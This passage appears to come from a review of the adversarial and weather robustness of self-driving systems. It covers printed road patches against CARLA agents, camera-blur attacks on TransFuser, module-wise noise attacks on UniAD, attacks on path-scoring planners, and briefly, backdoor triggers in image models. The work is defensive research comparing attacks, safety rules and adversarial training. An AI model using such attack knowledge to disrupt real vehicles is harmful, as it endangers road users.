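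The evidence that interpretability helps find faults is stronger. In their survey, Räuker and colleagues cite studies in which labelling neurons by the images they respond to exposed undesirable biases in a network. The same studies showed that attackers can exploit neurons that respond to several unrelated things, so this knowledge helps attackers as well as defenders. Overall, Räuker and colleagues call the state of interpretability research "largely unproductive" and ask for benchmarks that measure whether the tools help engineers diagnose and fix real problems.

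Named concepts should make some faults easier to spot. An attacker can plant a backdoor during training so that a hidden trigger in an image produces a chosen answer. *Birds look like cars* (2025) suggests that backdoors would be much easier to discover in a concept bottleneck model, because a person can compare the stated concepts with the photograph. If a trigger makes the model report wings on a car, the mistake is obvious. But the paper does not test this with human inspectors, and a trigger that worked through leaked information could leave every stated concept correct.

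## How do whole driving systems fare under attack and in bad weather?

Unlike a classifier, which only outputs a label, a self-driving car acts on its network's output many times a second, and each action changes what its cameras see next. Small errors can therefore build up, but the car's other sensors and rules might catch them.

### Three ways to build a driving system

A pipeline divides driving into steps. Perception finds lanes, vehicles and traffic lights, prediction estimates where other road users will go, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. Engineers usually build the steps separately and decide what passes between them, such as a box and a label for each vehicle.

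*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) reviews the usual arguments for and against modular pipelines. Engineers can trace a fault to one step and replace that step without redesigning the rest. But an early mistake, such as a misread traffic light, affects every later step. The boxes and labels passed to the planner also leave out details of the scene that it could have used.

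The second design is a single network that takes in camera images and outputs steering commands. ALVINN, which steered a vehicle in 1989, had one hidden layer of 29 units. This design is simple, and nobody has to decide which details of the scene matter. However, the network needs a large and varied set of driving examples, and finding out why it made a bad decision is hard.

The third design keeps the modules but trains them jointly, and driving researchers usually call it end-to-end too. UniAD, a well-known example from 2023, has modules for tracking vehicles, mapping the road, predicting how other road users will move and which areas they will occupy, and planning. The modules pass learned features to one another, and each has its own labels and loss. Supporters hope joint training will help the modules compensate for one another's errors.

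### A satellite signal that overrules the network

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked three complete driving agents in CARLA, a driving simulator. The agents, called Rails, NEAT and TCP, all see the road through cameras. The network in Rails outputs driving commands directly. NEAT and TCP predict waypoints, which are places the car should pass through next, and a PID controller steers towards them. A PID controller computes its command u from the error e, here the gap between the wanted and actual direction:

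$$u(t) = K_p\, e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(s)\,ds + K_d\, \frac{de}{dt}$$

The three terms respond to the current error, the accumulated error and the rate of change, and engineers choose the constants K.

NEAT and TCP also have a hand-written rule that uses the car's GPS position and the next point on its route. If the predicted waypoints lead too far from that point, the car ignores them and steers towards the route point. For example, if an attack makes the network aim sharply left when the route goes straight ahead, the rule keeps the car going straight.

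The attacker in these tests knew the network's weights and could place a printed patch on the road, but could not change the GPS signal and knew nothing about the rules or controllers. When there was no patch, all three agents drove through both test locations without a fault.

Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three agents, but they had to be adjusted for the simulator's lighting. On TCP, neither a patch optimised without this adjustment nor a patch of random noise stopped the car.

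Patches designed to steer the car off course fooled the networks in TCP and NEAT, but the cars stayed in their lanes, even when Wong and colleagues replaced the network's chosen direction with a constant left turn. With the GPS rules switched off, the patch made TCP leave its lane. NEAT still followed the road under the patch, probably because of its controller, but a forced left turn took it out of its lane.

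The rules protected the cars because they used a signal that the attacker could not change. A rule that relied on the network's perception of the road could have failed along with the network. The GPS rule checks only direction. GPS cannot show whether a red light or a pedestrian is ahead, so the rule could not detect a false order to stop.

These tests did not include an adaptive attack on the whole agent. An attacker who knew the rule might steer the car slightly off course without triggering it, and one who could forge GPS signals might use the rule itself to attack the car. Still, Wong and colleagues calculate that the rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. They also cite earlier work in which such rules caused errors in normal driving.

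### Working lidar did not save the car

TransFuser and InterFuser, two other agents for CARLA, combine cameras with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked only the agents' cameras, without access to either agent's network. The most damaging attack imitated sound waves that disturb a camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture.

They measured the result with CARLA's driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence. The penalty is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that hits two vehicles but finishes the route therefore scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 36.

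| Blurred frames | TransFuser's score | InterFuser's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 74.2 |
| Every 11th | 36.0 | 70.0 |
| Every 4th | 18.0 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Blurring about two of the simulator's 20 frames a second was enough to cut TransFuser's score by almost two thirds. Continuous blur made both agents almost useless even though their lidar still worked. This is probably because training with both sensors working does little to teach a network to drive without one of them. The network may come to depend on the camera, much as some image classifiers depend on a single easy cue.

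Sahu and colleagues credit InterFuser's smaller losses to a safety controller that limits its actions. The two agents also differ in other ways, so the controller may not be the whole explanation. The controller also made InterFuser drive so slowly and stop so often that it ran out of time even without an attack.

All the tests used one 1.1-kilometre route, and chance clearly affected the scores. InterFuser scored 100 under some kinds of electromagnetic interference, higher than its score with clean images. The collapse under continuous blur is too large to attribute to chance, but smaller differences between the agents could be due to it.

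Sahu and colleagues also built a detector that identified attacked images with 100% accuracy. They trained it on the same three types of attack used in the test, and the attacker did not try to evade it. They suggest that a car could respond to a detected attack by stopping safely. That might prevent a crash, but an attacker who only wanted to stop the car would still succeed.

### How errors pass from module to module

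In *RobustE2E*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared UniAD with ST-P3, a simpler jointly trained system with one module each for perception, prediction and planning. They tested both on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, and measured the average distance between the planned path and the correct one. Attacks raised this error from 1.08 to 1.72 metres for UniAD and from 1.58 to 2.88 metres for ST-P3.

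UniAD's tracking accuracy fell by 74%, while its lane-mapping accuracy fell by only about 5%. The map was still good, but it could not make up for the vehicles that the tracker had lost.

Jiang and colleagues then added adversarial noise to UniAD at one point at a time. Nearly every later module got worse, which suggests that the planner can do little to recover from earlier errors. But the noise that most damaged an intermediate module was usually not the noise that most damaged the plan. Noise designed to harm the plan raised the error in predicted motion by only 0.19 metres on average, compared with 2.32 metres for noise designed to harm nearby modules, yet it tended to harm the plan more. An engineer who tests each module of a pipeline separately could therefore miss the perturbations that matter most for driving.

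Errors can also grow once the car is moving. Jiang and colleagues prepared noise using nuScenes recordings and added it to the camera images while ST-P3 drove in CARLA. ST-P3's driving score fell from 88.2 to 29.5, and in one test the car swerved into oncoming traffic.

In *Attack End-to-End Autonomous Driving through Module-Wise Noise* (2024), Wang, Zhang and colleagues added noise to UniAD's input images and to the signals between its modules at the same time. They chose the noise to raise the sum of all the modules' losses.

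| Attack on UniAD | Planning error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.09 m | 0.32% |
| Same noise on every image | 1.31 m | 0.45% |
| Noise designed for each image | 2.90 m | 2.27% |
| Noise on images and between modules | 5.37 m | 4.33% |

The connections between modules gave this attacker more places to add noise, and the errors accumulated on the way to the planner. The attack is less convincing as a practical threat, because someone who can change signals inside the car's computer could probably change the steering command directly.

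In *Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping*, Dinashi (2026) studied a system with one network that detects lanes and another that chooses the steering angle. Attacks on the steering network quickly made the car fail, while attacks on the lane detector needed much larger perturbations to do similar harm. Random noise as large as the successful perturbations had almost no effect on steering.

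This seems to conflict with the results for UniAD, where perception was the most important target. But the steering network in Dinashi's system receives the camera image as well as the detected lanes, so it does some perception of its own, and an attacker can target it without fooling the lane detector. A lane map can filter out a perturbation only if the next module receives no other data about the road.

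### Adversarial training for modules

Dinashi adversarially trained only the steering network, and the car became safer in simulation. Knowing which module was weakest made this targeted repair possible, an advantage that supporters claim for modular design.

*Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* instead trains all of UniAD's modules together. In each round, it adds noise to the images and the signals between modules, again choosing the noise to raise the sum of all the losses. It also adjusts the weight of each loss during training so that no module dominates. The table gives UniAD's planning error in metres.

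| Training | Clean | PGD attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.08 | 2.43 | 2.55 |
| Adversarial, noise on images only | 1.46 | 2.00 | 2.31 |
| Adversarial, noise on images and between modules | 1.28 | 1.72 | 1.78 |

The module-wise version did better than image-only adversarial training in all three columns, including clean images. But it did worse against an attack that takes a single gradient step, with an error of 1.62 metres compared with 1.47. Choosing the noise to raise the sum of the losses worked better than targeting the planning loss alone or giving each module noise aimed at its own loss. This defence uses UniAD's division into modules but keeps the joint training.

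In another test, the researchers froze one module while they adversarially trained the others. Freezing the tracker, which is near the input, did little harm and sometimes helped, but freezing the planner did a lot of harm. Bakiskan and colleagues similarly found that later layers of a classifier can learn to compensate for a fragile first layer if they are trained last, on attacked images.

The results for VAD, a second driving system, are harder to believe. After module-wise training, its planning error was 1.08 metres on clean images but only 0.89 metres under PGD. An effective attack should not make a planner more accurate, so this one was probably too weak to measure VAD's robustness. The CARLA results are also unclear. An attack lowered VAD's driving score from 37.7 to 25.6. The paper gives the score after adversarial training as 35.4 in a table, which would be a near-complete recovery,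 but as 26.9 in the text, which would be almost no improvement.

### Planners that choose from a list of paths

Many recent planners start with a fixed list of possible paths. A network scores each path from the camera images, sometimes after refining the paths, and the car follows the highest-scoring one. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four such planners.

The best scores are often close together, so a small change in them can send the car along a completely different route. Suppose a safe path scores 0.52 and a dangerous one 0.49. A perturbation that lowers the first score by 0.02 and raises the second by 0.02 makes the car choose the dangerous path.

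Bouzidi and colleagues used PGD with the usual limit of 8/255 and changed only the front camera's image. They tested the planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark that checks a planned path of about four seconds against recorded traffic. The planning score combines safety, comfort and progress.

| Planner | Collisions, clean | Collisions, attacked | Planning score, clean | Planning score, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
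| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 38.4% | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 50.7% | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 45.0% | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 25.8% | 0.83 | 0.50 |

GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense also predict whether each path would cause a collision or leave the road and include these predictions in the path's score, but this did not stop the attack. The predictions use the same features as the rest of the score, so one perturbation can corrupt both. The GPS rule in TCP was more robust because its information came from a different source.

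None of the four planners checks the chosen path with a separate safety filter, and Bouzidi and colleagues suggest adding one. To be independent, the filter would need its own information about obstacles, for example from radar or lidar.

The attacker needs the planner's weights and access to the camera feed. A patch that could be printed and attached to other vehicles was much less effective in simulation. Across many drives, it raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1.3% to 13.6% and GTRS-Dense's from 0.7% to 2.9%.

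### Blur, darkness and snow

The newest planners include vision-language-action models, which build on large models trained on images and text. In *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), Fu, Guo and colleagues tested many of them on NAVSIM with the same corrupted images. The table shows how many points each one lost on the planning score, scaled here from 0 to 100. ReCogDrive comes in versions with two and eight billion parameters.

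| Model | Clean score | Blur | Half brightness | Motion blur | Heavy JPEG compression | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, 2 billion | 90.7 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| ReCogDrive, 8 billion | 90.9 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| WAM-Flow | 90.4 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Qwen-Drive | 90.5 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 5.3 | 9.1 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 2.5 |

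The clean scores are within 1.4 points of one another, but the losses vary widely. AutoVLA lost the most, although it takes 12 images as input, from three cameras at four moments. Extra images help little when the same corruption affects all of them. Snow also reversed the order of 17 of the 55 pairs of models.

Training a version of the smaller ReCogDrive on blurred and darkened images reduced the average number of points it lost to those two corruptions from 2.20 to 0.38, without lowering its score on clean images. The training also helped with motion blur, but hardly at all with compression or noise. Later reinforcement learning, which rewards the planner for good drives, removed some of the gain.

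Fu and colleagues also tested end-to-end training. The smaller ReCogDrive normally keeps its vision-language model frozen while the planner trains. They built a larger system and trained both parts together, so the planner's error also updated the vision-language model. This helped only when the training images included corruptions, so that learning robust features reduced the training error. The final system scored 91.3 on clean images and averaged 90.8 on the five corruptions.

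The losses in the table are small compared with TransFuser's collapse under blur, but the models, the blur and the test all differed. NAVSIM scores one short plan at a time and then returns to the recorded drive, so mistakes cannot build up as they did for TransFuser. A loss of three points on NAVSIM could therefore mean much worse driving over a whole journey.

Jiang and colleagues applied 17 corruptions, including artificial fog, frost, snow and rain, to the nuScenes recordings. Weather harmed UniAD's planning more than noise, blur or digital distortion did. ST-P3 was most sensitive to noise, which raised its planning error by 2.48 metres, compared with 1.09 metres for the other three groups combined. Overall, the corruptions did much less harm than the attacks.

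Artificial weather may miss some of the difficulties of real weather. *ObsDriveBench* (2026) tests vision-language models on real fog, rain, snow and poor light, using data from several kinds of sensor. Existing models consistently performed worse in these conditions. Training a model first on normal weather, then with reinforcement learning on bad weather, made it more robust.

### What radar and lidar add

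Cars often carry several kinds of sensor because bad weather affects each one differently. According to *VLM-CASE* (2026), rain, fog and snow weaken and scatter the signals that cameras, lidar and radar rely on, and falling snow adds false points to lidar readings. But combining sensors with different strengths can keep detection working in fog and rain. Radar is especially useful because it still measures distance and speed reliably in bad weather, as Kapse notes.

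The robotaxi company Waymo uses all three. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) also describes heaters and an automatic cleaning system that keep the sensors clear. The company says its cars handle rain and fog and have driven tens of thousands of miles in snow. It does not report how much performance falls in each kind of weather or how much each sensor helps.

Driving in snow takes more than good perception, because a snow-covered road can have half the grip of a dry one, or less. Waymo says its cars detect low grip and adjust their speed and braking. A benchmark that changes only the images doesn't test how a system handles low grip.

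The benefit of redundant sensors also depends on how the system uses them. TransFuser's lidar worked throughout the blur attack, but the car still crashed. A separate rule can let a second sensor override the camera. A network that combines the two has to learn when to discount the camera's input, so its training data probably need to include examples of camera failure.

### No matched comparison exists

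No published study appears to compare a pipeline, a single network and a jointly trained hybrid using the same data and sensors, under the same attacks or weather. Kapse also lists the lack of standard benchmarks for fair comparison as a gap in the field.

The closest comparisons each vary something besides the design. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) used the same attack on TransFuser and on SimLingo, a vision-language-action model. The attack succeeded in 88% of tests on TransFuser in common traffic scenes and in 87% of tests on SimLingo in daytime scenes. These similar figures are only weak evidence that the design hardly matters, because TransFuser's dataset had 228,000 frames and SimLingo's had 3.1 million, TransFuser also uses lidar, and the test scenes were different.

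Researchers don't use the labels "modular" and "end-to-end" consistently. Zeng and colleagues use TransFuser as their example of a modular architecture, while Sahu and colleagues describe it as an end-to-end agent, distinct from modular systems.

The comparison of UniAD and ST-P3 used the same recorded drives. Attacks raised UniAD's planning error by 59% and ST-P3's by 82%, and Jiang and colleagues attribute UniAD's smaller increase to its additional modules. They may be right, but the two systems differ in many other ways. Both also train their modules jointly, so the comparison cannot show how training them separately would affect robustness.

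A better-controlled test by Fu and colleagues shows that the design of a single component can matter a great deal. They changed only the last stage of the planner and kept the training data and camera input the same. In their standard planner, this stage uses diffusion to refine noise into a path. Replacing it with a network that outputs the path directly increased the loss under blur by 7.7 points, and replacing it with one that picks from a fixed set of actions increased the loss by 23.3 points.

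Koh and colleagues' bird experiment compared joint and separate training of the same two modules. Researchers could run the missing test in the same way, by training UniAD's modules with and without gradients passing between them and then attacking both versions.
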